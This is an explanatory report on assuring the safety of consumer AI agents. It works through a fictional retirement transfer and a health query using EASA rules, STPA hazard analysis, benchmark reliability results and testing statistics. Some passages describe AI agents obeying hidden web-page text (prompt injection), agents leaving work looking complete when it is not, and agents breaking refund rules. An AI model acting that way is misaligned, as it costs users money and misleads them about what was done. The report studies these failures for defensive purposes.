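EASA is still writing its rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace reported was planned for 2026, will connect those specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and systems that work without a person present. It took comments on the draft until August 12 (EASA, 2026). In September, EASA still described both documents as proposals in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

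Under the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept no learned components at level A or B. EASA also told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a certified system may not keep learning while in use, so changes to a model must go through a controlled update.

The 2024 paper also grades systems by who decides and acts. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries it out, as when an agent only informs or recommends. At Level 2, the system can act while a person oversees it and can override it, which is close to acting after approval. At Level 3, the system has full authority, as when an agent renews a prescription under a standing permission. A training manager quoted by Halldale said EASA did not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

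A general-purpose agent may fall outside the framework. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the new draft's opening chapters, EASA would allow language models only under strict limits and within AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. An agent that handles only retirement transfers might meet that description, but one that also books restaurants and reads blood tests probably would not.

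### The two tasks on both scales

Neither scheme was made for a consumer agent, but each can still be used to classify the worst outcome of Task B. Both are hard to apply to Task A.

| Scheme | Task A: the user loses the savings | Task B: the agent misses heart failure and the user dies |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation failure class | None fits | Hazardous, because one person dies |
| Aviation software level | None follows | B |
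| ISO 14971 severity | Unclear | The top of a typical scale |
| IEC 62304 class | Apparently A, the lightest | C, unless outside controls make the risk acceptable |

On this reading, EASA would not at first accept a learned component as dangerous as Task B's in an aircraft.

In Task A, it is hard to decide what counts as harm. ISO 14971 covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. A lawyer might argue that savings are property, but the standard is about medical devices, and typical severity scales rank injuries. IEC 62304 also classifies software by the injury it could cause, so software that could lose $180,000 might need less proof than software that could cause a mild rash. A maker could write its own scale, based on how much of the savings a user could lose and whether anyone could recover the money, but there would be no accepted probability target to go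 with it.

Aviation's numbers don't transfer easily to Task B either. The limit for a hazardous failure is about one in ten million flight hours, and conversations have no equivalent unit. If a maker applied the same number to each person who asks about health in a given week, and there are more than 300 million such people by OpenAI's count, the limit would allow about 30 deaths a week. But the FAA describes a hazardous failure as one that may happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of a type. To keep to three deaths in ten years, the agent could make a fatal error for only about one user in 50 billion each week, a standard no doctor could meet. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that small risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale, but a limit based only on the total would rule out any adviser with enough users.

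### Safe compared with what?

An absolute rate is the easiest yardstick to state but the hardest to justify for a new product. Even aviation's figure began as a comparison, with the British officials starting from the accident rate of their day. A regulator could do the same for Task A by measuring how often people lose money when they make these transfers themselves, deciding how much of that loss to allow an agent, and dividing that amount among the ways the agent can fail. The regulator would also have to decide how much loss people should accept, which Bloomfield and Rushby regard as a social and political question. They report that people have judged deaths caused by autonomous vehicles 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers.

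A competent human adviser is a more natural comparison for Task B. A nurse on a telephone helpline can't examine the user either, so the nurse and the agent could answer the same cases. A higher average score for the agent wouldn't be enough proof, because it could come from better answers about colds while the agent missed more heart failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety-critical fields set targets for their worst failures, whereas AI benchmarks mostly report average success. A faulty model update could also give thousands of people the same wrong answer in a day, while one nurse's bad habit affects only that nurse's callers.

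Comparing the agent with no advice is the most generous test for Task B. Someone who would otherwise ignore the breathlessness may be better off with an adviser that is sometimes wrong. But many users would have called a nurse or pharmacist, and a reassuring answer from the agent could stop them from getting better advice.

The same comparison sets a much stricter standard for Task A. If the user does nothing, the money usually stays invested in the old employer's plan, perhaps with higher fees. Almost any serious error by the agent would leave the user worse off than that. Lower fees and less paperwork would therefore justify only a very small chance of losing the $180,000, whereas an agent advising on breathlessness could make a fair number of mistakes and still do more good than harm.

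## How would the hazards of such an agent be found?

Before a maker can judge how much proof its agent needs, someone has to work out what could go wrong, which engineers call hazard analysis. Older methods mostly look for something that breaks or departs from its design, but an agent can lose a user's money while all its parts work as designed.

### Three older methods

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail, why, and what would follow. For example, dirt might make a valve stick closed and cut off the water. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) traces the method to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems. NASA later used FMEA on Apollo. In Task A, the retirement transfer, an FMEA would list a browser that crashes, a login that expires and a website that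 goes down. Most of these would only delay the transfer. Because FMEA starts from failures and considers them one at a time, it would miss an agent that accurately fills in the form for the wrong kind of payment.

*Fault tree analysis* works backwards from the accident. Bell Laboratories developed it in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. In one early tree, a hot-water tank bursts if the relief valve fails and a fault in the temperature control keeps the gas burning. Joining causes with "and" and "or" lets engineers find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident. But a tree contains only the causes that analysts think of. Thomas describes one for an aircraft collision-warning system that left out the possibility of a controller not noticing an alert. The method also has no rule for when to stop breaking causes down, and analysts often put everything about the software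 into one box marked "software failure". In Task A that box would be marked "the agent chooses wrongly", and the tree would leave out nearly everything worth knowing about how that could happen.

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks for deviations by applying guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" to each step of a design. HAZOP is the most promising of the older methods for Task A. If the design includes the step "the old plan pays the new account", then "other than" prompts the team to ask who else the plan could pay. But the team can only ask this if somebody has written the step down, and an agent works out its steps as it goes, from a request that may be no more than "move my retirement money".

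### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to deal with accidents in which nothing breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its legs, sensors and software all worked as designed. The landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, as expected, but the software's requirements didn't mention these signals. The software most likely treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

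Analysts use STPA to look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and for missing or misleading feedback that could lead a person or a program to give them. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and more. They are the method's main developers and cite presentations at their own workshops, so this claim needs some caution. Even without that claim, STPA suits computer-use agents because they work by reading feedback and issuing commands.

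### Task A, step by step

STPA starts with losses, meaning anything of value that the people affected could lose. This includes money, so STPA avoids the problem that the medical-device standards have with Task A. Three losses are enough here: the user loses savings, the user pays tax that a correct transfer would have avoided, or a stranger gets the user's account details.

Next come the hazards, which STPA describes as states of the whole system. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten and leaving individual parts out of them, because naming a part too early makes other causes easy to overlook. For Task A they could be:

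- H1: Retirement money is outside any retirement account.
- H2: Retirement money is in an account that the user doesn't own.
- H3: Retirement money is in an investment that the user hasn't agreed to.
- H4: Somebody who has no need of the user's account details has them.

Reversing a hazard gives a *safety constraint*. For H1, the money must stay inside retirement accounts throughout the move. A constraint can also apply after the hazard has occurred. If the money leaves, somebody must notice in time to put it back.

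The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The user gives the agent a request, approvals and, if necessary, an order to stop. The agent sends clicks, text and forms to the websites of the old plan and the new provider. The old plan's website passes the request to the plan administrator, who pays out the money. In the other direction, the administrator reports the status of the request, the websites display it, and the agent summarises it for the user.

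Even this simple diagram shows a gap in how information reaches the user. US rules require the administrator to explain the user's options in writing, including the right to a direct transfer. If the website puts that explanation on a page with a "continue" button, the agent receives it and the user may never see it.

In STPA, analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe and sort the answers into four types. They treat commands from people and software the same way.

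| Type | Agent's transfer request | Agent's investment order | User's permission to use the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent never sends it, and the user thinks the move is under way | The money arrives and stays in cash | The agent can't open the new account to check that the money arrived |
| Given wrongly | The agent asks for a payout to the user | The agent buys the wrong fund or enters the wrong amount | The user allows payments to any account |
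| Wrong time or order | The agent sends it before the new account is open | The agent places it before the money arrives, and the provider takes the money from the user's bank account | The user approves the form before the agent has finished it |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply | Does not apply | The user leaves the permission in place afterwards, or withdraws it halfway through |

The last type applies only to commands that continue over time. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe command belongs to one of them. They also insist that each entry state the situation in which the command is unsafe, since few commands are always unsafe. For example, a payout is the right choice for a user who needs the cash.

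### The wrong payout in numbers

In a direct transfer, the old plan pays the new account and withholds no tax. If it pays the user instead, it must generally withhold 20% for income tax, even if the user intends to deposit the money in the new account, according to *Topic no. 413, Rollovers from retirement plans* from the IRS, the US tax agency. The user has 60 days from receiving the money to deposit it.

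Assume none of the $180,000 has been taxed yet. The plan withholds $36,000 and sends the user $144,000. To keep the full amount untaxed, the user has to deposit $180,000 in the new account, including $36,000 from other money. The withheld $36,000 counts as tax already paid, but any refund comes only after the user files a tax return. Because the user is 50, which is under 59½, a 10% additional tax applies to whatever stays out of the new account, unless the user qualifies for an exception.

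| Deposited within 60 days | Amount that counts as income | Additional tax |
|---|---|---|
| $180,000, including $36,000 from elsewhere | $0 | $0 |
| $144,000 | $36,000 | $3,600 |
| Nothing | $180,000 | $18,000 |

The IRS's *COVID-19 relief for retirement plans and IRAs* works through the same calculation for a 42-year-old with $10,000. In the middle row, the user also owes ordinary income tax on the $36,000. At an illustrative rate of 22%, that would be $7,920. The user would have owed some of this in retirement anyway, but the $3,600 is lost.

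An agent could easily end up in the middle row without any sign of trouble. It has deposited every dollar that reached the user's bank account, both websites show a completed transaction, and its closing message can truthfully say so. The user may discover the shortfall while preparing a tax return, long after the 60 days have passed. The IRS may waive the deadline if the user missed it for reasons beyond their control, but it isn't clear that an agent's mistake would qualify.

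### Why the agent would choose it

STPA's last step is to write *causal scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a safe one could still go wrong. Several could lead to H1:

- The website has already selected "pay me", and the agent leaves the setting alone.
- The agent treats a "distribution" and a "rollover" as the same thing, because the explanation is behind a link that it didn't open.
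- A direct transfer needs a letter from the new provider and a payout doesn't, and the agent's instructions favour finishing quickly.
- A web page contains text that the user can't see, and the model follows it as an instruction. STPA handles an attack like this as one more possible cause of bad feedback, so it doesn't need a separate analysis.
- The agent correctly requests a direct transfer, but the plan sends the user a cheque made out to the new account, which the IRS permits. The user doesn't know what it is for and puts it in a drawer.

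These scenarios lead to more specific constraints. The agent must not request a payout unless the user has asked for cash. It must read the description of every payment option before choosing one. Text on a web page must not change where the money goes. If money reaches the user's bank account, the user must learn within a day how much the plan withheld and when the 60 days end. Software outside the model could enforce the first constraint by blocking the request, but checking whether the agent had understood the payment options would be much harder.

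*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a simpler agent, which resolves calendar clashes. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in an email to the user's colleagues. This leak happens without an attacker and with the calendar and email tools both working. The researchers turned the hazard into rules about which data may go into an email, then had a program search every sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, in a small mathematical model of the agent. It found leaks only when the rules were absent. The researchers have yet to build the software that would enforce the rules in a real agent.

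### Task B: breathlessness and a refill

In Task B the losses are death or serious illness from late treatment, and injury from a medicine. One hazard is that a user who needs urgent care isn't seeking it. Another is that a user is taking a medicine that a doctor would now stop.

The first hazard could arise from missing history. Suppose the user had a heart attack ten years ago and the hospital's records aren't connected to the agent. The user assumes the agent has read everything and doesn't mention the heart attack. The agent finds no heart disease in the records it has and advises a routine appointment, which might be reasonable for the patient described in those records. The constraint is that the agent must ask about past heart and lung disease before it advises anything less than same-day care.

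The second hazard could arise from an outdated medication list, but the refill can also be dangerous when the list is correct. Beta-blockers, a common type of blood-pressure medicine, can make breathing harder for people with asthma. An agent that treats the symptom and the refill as separate tasks could advise an appointment next week and meanwhile order more of the drug that is causing the symptom. An FMEA of either task would probably reveal nothing wrong. An analyst using STPA would ask whether "request a refill" is safe when the user has a new symptom, and the resulting constraint would be to hold the refill until a clinician or pharmacist has considered that symptom.

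Reassuring language can lead a user to ignore correct advice. The agent might write that breathlessness is very common and usually harmless, and that the user should see a doctor today. The user might then remember only the reassurance and wait. In STPA's terms, the agent gave a safe command but the user didn't carry it out. A test that checks only whether the answer contains "see a doctor today" would count it as a success. The agent should put the urgency first and leave out reassurance that weakens it.

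### Published lists of agent hazards

A maker can start from a published list of risks. In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a community that publishes security guidance, released a list of ten risks for agents, compiled with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Giskard (2025) lists all ten, including agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, cascading failures and human-agent trust exploitation. Goal hijack covers the hidden text in Task A. The wrong payout fits less well because the list is mainly about security. The closest entry is tool misuse, which can result from an ambiguous request as well as an attack, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

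In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) offer a way to generate a list of hazards. The analyst combines something the agent has or can do, such as using a computer or making transactions, with a way to fail (agent error, manipulation by an attacker or a tool malfunction) and one of nine kinds of hazard. None of the nine plainly covers a user who loses money through an honest mistake. Khoo, Foo and Lee also suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support, which keeps the list manageable but removes hazards that nobody has encountered yet.

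Other lists include more ordinary mistakes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that cancels a doctor's appointment after a user asks it to plan the day efficiently. The sample list for a healthcare agent in *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) includes explanations so simple that they mislead the patient, a problem close to the reassuring tone in Task B. It draws on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository of more than 1,600 risks. Even with a catalogue of that size, an analyst needs to know the subject. To find the wrong payout, for example, the analyst has to know that US plans withhold 20%.

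### Can AI do the analysis?

Language models know a good deal about tax rules and can write a table of unsafe commands in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that in tests of earlier models, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands ChatGPT-4 produced for STPA. In a HAZOP test of four models, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (*SAFARI*, September 2026) ran a larger test using 3,000 hazard analyses by professional car engineers, all about a vehicle that delivers drive force when it shouldn't. Nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, described each hazard and rated its risk. They named the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for matching the engineers' account of how the situation leads to danger was only 0.20 out of 1. The best score for assigning the right safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure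 that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. When told to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly put 41% of the cases that needed special safety measures into the category that needs none, up from 15% without that instruction. Newer models may do better, and the results for cars may not apply to pensions. Still, a model that lists "payout to the user" as a hazard but rates it as harmless would be little help in Task A.

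Software can at least make the analysis systematic. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of a command and one of the four types. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. They then ran the tool on its own design to see whether it would recover the 21 principles that govern its analyses. A strong pair of models recovered 18 and a weaker pair 12, so a full table can still leave things out. The model also writes the control structure, and any command missing from it never gets an entry.

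Siddique is more concerned about the effect on the engineers. Those who start from a model's draft tend to check what is in it and spend less time looking for what is missing. Siddique estimates, without having measured it, that 60% to 70% of their effort goes into checking. The suggested remedy, which takes little extra work, is for the engineers to complete their own analysis first and then ask the model what they missed.

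### Why the list can't be shown to be complete

Nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete, even for a conventional machine. As Siddique notes, some failures become known only through incidents, often years after the design is final. The maker of an infusion pump can still reasonably argue that its list is nearly complete, because the pump has a fixed set of functions and hospitals have reported problems with similar pumps for years.

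The maker of a general-purpose agent can't argue this way, because the agent has no fixed set of functions. STPA's four types cover every way a command can be unsafe, but only for commands already on the list. For a computer-use agent, an analyst could list the actions the software executes, such as "click" and "type". That list is short and complete, but whether a click is safe depends on the page, the account and the request, which vary without limit. The analyst could instead list meaningful commands, such as "request a transfer". Each can be analysed, but any new request can add another. If the user in Task A writes "and use some of it to pay off my brother's loan", the agent has to give a command and pay a recipient that no engineer has considered.

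*ARGOS* (2026) makes the same argument about robots. Existing AI-assisted methods start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and this fails when the robot's behaviour comes from people's open-ended instructions. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent partly because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent with a wide scope. A maker who analysed only retirement transfers could list the payment options and the few commands involved, and an outside expert could check the list.

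Working down from the losses helps with requests that nobody foresaw. H1 to H4 don't mention any particular website or command, so they still apply to the brother's loan. Paying it would take retirement money out of a retirement account, which is H1. A maker can therefore guard against a hazard without knowing every way to reach it, as long as something can detect the hazard in time. Software can detect that money is about to leave a retirement account, but it can't reliably detect that a breathless user has decided to wait until Monday.

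## How reliable are agents, and how much testing is enough?

Hazard analysis can show that an agent might request the wrong kind of payout in Task A, the retirement transfer, but not how often it would do so. To measure that, the maker also has to run the agent many times and count the errors. Researchers usually do this with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of practice tasks, and publish the share that the agent completes. That share is a poor guide to whether the agent would complete the same task again, or how much damage it does when it fails.

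### Twelve measures instead of one

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured these things separately in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three companies have since released stronger models.

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under the airline's rules. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the remaining 26.

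Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded requests, with tools that sometimes failed, and with data in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate language model checked the log for places where the agent had broken a rule. The team used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups.

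| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result each time; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Confidence matches the success rate (calibration); confidence is higher on the tasks the agent gets right (discrimination); a combined score (the Brier score) |
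| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of the rules it does break |

*Outcome consistency* measures how closely the results of repeated runs of the same task agree. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Four successes in five runs give a *p* of 0.8 and a score of 0.6², or 0.36. Three successes in five score only 0.04. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the score depends only on how much the results vary. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

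An agent that completes 60% of tasks may complete the same 60% every time, in which case its maker can find the other 40% and block them. If instead every task succeeds six times in ten, nobody can predict which transfer will fail. Running each task five times gives only weak evidence of which kind of agent it is. Even if every result were a coin toss, the agent would average 0.2 for consistency rather than 0, because five tosses can't split evenly and often come out four to one.

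### Small gains in two years

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because averaging one catastrophe with 99 harmless tasks would hide the catastrophe.

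Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order. The order matters in Task A because the money has to arrive before the agent invests it.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, although most models remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An agent with good calibration but poor discrimination may correctly estimate that it gets about 80% of transfers right, but its confidence scores don't reliably show which ones, so its maker can't rely on it to hand the doubtful transfers back to the user.

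Most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats. Many still had trouble when the request was reworded, more so on GAIA than on τ-bench. This is surprising, since users reword requests far more often than airlines change their databases.

The newest models broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. For every model, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. This finding is the closest to Task A, but it comes from 26 tasks at one fictional airline. GPT-4o judged the violations, and it was older than most of the models it judged.

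### Newer models on longer tasks

In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The agents worked from screenshots on 300 tasks across computers, phones and websites, and a task took a person 68 steps on average. The researchers graded only the final state, such as the saved file or the completed booking.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the agents, with an average success rate of 68.5% across the platforms, compared with 77.3% for people who had not seen the tasks before. The agents' results varied widely by platform. Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8% of the tasks on Linux, well above the human 74.6%, but only 18.8% on iOS. People scored between 73% and 83% on every platform.

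Some of the failures would be serious if real money were involved. In a simulated bank, one agent sent the same transfer twice. In a simulated travel service, another made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and one that the user wanted was missing. Shen and colleagues also describe agents that didn't save a change but left the screen looking right, so a user who glanced at it would probably think the task was done.

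OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks, is harder. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Steel.dev, a website that tracks published scores, lists a partial score and a strict score. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches, and a task has about 27 of them on average. The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent reaches every checkpoint. In a run by Snorkel AI, a company that helped create the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 68.3% and a strict score of 31.4%. Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.1 reached 77.9% and 41.7%, though Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. The strict score is the relevant one for a retirement transfer, because a single error, such as the wrong payment method, makes the form wrong even if everything else is right.

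*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong et al., 2026) examines the steps an agent takes as well as the result. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on a test built from more than 2,800 subgoals, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Typical faults included clicking in the wrong place and taking actions unrelated to the subgoal.

Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* ranking includes the newest public models' scores on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks contributed by experts. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. These tasks are much harder than filling in a transfer form, so the scores don't estimate how often Task A would fail. They do show that even the best models are far from completing everything an expert might ask of them.

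### The same task again

A single success rate also doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. Newer models show the same gap on business and financial work.

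| Benchmark | Model | Average run succeeds | Every run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audits, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Financial audits, 8 runs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| Financial audits, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Business workflows, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Business workflows, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |

In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight audit runs 44% of the time. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, that figure would be only about 5%, so the model's failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows this directly for business tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, failed 106 in every run, and had mixed results on the other 160. A maker could use such a record to limit an agent to the tasks it passed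 in every run.

These results are more encouraging than the small gains Rabanser and colleagues found. On the same business tasks, the older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 32% of runs, and it passed only 15.5% of tasks in all 20 runs. The later model roughly doubled the pass rate and tripled the share of tasks passed in every run.

The gap almost disappears for the most capable models in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), where agents call services through APIs instead of reading a screen. These models' rate of success in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate. For GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, the difference was 26.3 points. The benchmark also covers different tasks, so the API connection may not explain the whole difference from screen-based agents. Still, a maker who can get an official connection to a retirement plan has good reason to prefer it to having the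 agent click through the plan's website.

Vague requests cause part of the variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state exactly what counted as success. The GPT-5 agent then completed 58% of tasks in all three runs, up from 45%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 67%, up from 61%. Removing the randomness in how a model picks its words gave mixed results and made one of three smaller models worse. In Task A, asking "Do you want the old plan to pay the new account directly?" could therefore help the agent more than removing that randomness.

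### How many clean tests a claim needs

A maker first has to decide what counts as a failure. An agent that gives up halfway through a transfer has failed, but the user has lost only time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a claim of reliability requires a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. They would count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the agent completed the task correctly, and would count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks the information to continue and asks a person.

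Suppose the maker of the fictional agent wants to claim that it requests an unwanted payout in fewer than one in 10,000 transfers. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, each test would have a 0.9999 chance of being clean, and *n* independent tests would all be clean with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches 29,956. So after about 30,000 clean tests the maker can make the claim with 95% confidence, because an agent with a failure rate of one in 10,000 or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

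For any failure rate *p*, the calculation starts from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05). The right side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With no failures in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By this rule, benchmarks can support only weak claims about reliability. A perfect score on 26 different tasks, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used from τ-bench, would leave room for a failure rate of about 11%. A perfect score on the 300 tasks of OS-Omni would leave room for 1%. Claude Opus 5 passed one business task in all 20 attempts, but it could still fail that task about one time in seven.

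At a million tasks a day, one failure in 10,000 is 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. The true failure rate may be much lower than this upper bound, but 30,000 tests without a failure aren't enough to show that.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures at a million tasks a day | Cost at $15.70 a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day | $4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day | $470,000 |
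| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 a day | $47 million |
| 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion | 1 a year | $17 billion |

The price is Steel.dev's listed cost per task for an agent from the company Simular on OSWorld 2.0. A retirement transfer would probably be cheaper to test, and prices change quickly. Time is less of an obstacle. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the same benchmark, so 100 copies could run 30,000 tests in a little over eight days. A large company can therefore afford to test for a failure rate of one in 10,000.

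Testing only dangerous cases can reduce the number of tests needed. Pan and colleagues recommend designing tests to bring out rare, severe failures. In Task B, suppose that one in 100 users who report breathlessness needs emergency care, and that the maker wants the agent to miss an emergency in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations with users who report breathlessness. The maker then has to show that the agent misses fewer than one in 100 emergencies, which takes about 300 tests on emergency cases with no misses. This reduction depends on knowing how common emergencies are among the agent's users. The one-in-10,000 figure also understates the risk to the people who matter most, since the agent could still miss up to one in 100 of those who have an emergency.

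### After one failure

If the agent fails once in 30,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the maker can claim only a rate below about one in 6,300. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, the maker needs about 47,400 tests if the agent fails once and about 63,000 if it fails twice.

The maker also has to choose these numbers in advance. Suppose it plans 30,000 tests, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 47,400. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. More extensions would raise that probability further. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for reporting on agents in finance, recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. It also keeps each measure separate, so that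 a good score for consistency can't make up for broken rules.

The maker may prefer to fix the fault. It then has a different agent, and strictly the count starts again from zero.

### Where testing runs out

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, did similar arithmetic for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets it would take three billion hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 340 years for a thousand running in parallel.

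Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. Engineers can track how failures become rarer as they fix faults, then extrapolate the trend, but this still takes far too much testing to establish a rate that low. Alternatively, separate teams can each write a version of the program, and the computers can compare answers. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But experiments had shown that separate programmers make some of the same mistakes, so engineers can't assume independence. They would have to test the combined system for as long as a single program to show that joint failures are rare enough.

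Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, came to the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In their analysis, someone with no earlier reason to trust a system who sees it run for a thousand hours without failing should expect about an even chance that it will run for another thousand without failing.

If we start by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, then after an agent completes *n* test tasks without a failure, the chance that it also completes the next *m* tasks without one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 30,000 tests without a failure, the agent has about a 50% chance of completing its next 30,000 tasks without one. At a million tasks a day, it would finish those 30,000 in 43 minutes, and its chance of getting through the whole day without a failure is about 3%.

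Littlewood and Strigini didn't think other evidence would make up for the limits of testing in the most critical systems. A careful development process, mathematical proofs and experience with similar products all help, but even together they couldn't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Consumer agents don't need to meet aviation's figure for every mistake, but a company that claims only one serious error a year across hundreds of millions of tasks faces the same limit.

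### Starting from other evidence

Other evidence can give more support to a modest claim. *Bayesian* methods start with a belief about the failure rate and revise it as test results come in. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no engineer can honestly supply. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the engineers state only one or two things that their evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits those statements. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues developed this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

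In Task A, the maker could put ordinary software between the agent and the plan's website to block any payout the user hasn't asked for. Engineers can review that code line by line. Suppose the review makes them 90% confident that unwanted payouts get through at most once in 100,000 transfers, but they want to claim at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

The least favourable case puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 100,000. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where the agent is bad enough to break the claim but as hard as possible to catch. After *n* clean tests, the confidence in the claim is at least

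0.9 × (0.99999)ⁿ / [0.9 × (0.99999)ⁿ + 0.1 × (0.9999)ⁿ].

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks much faster than the first, because a worse agent is less likely to keep passing. Confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 tests.

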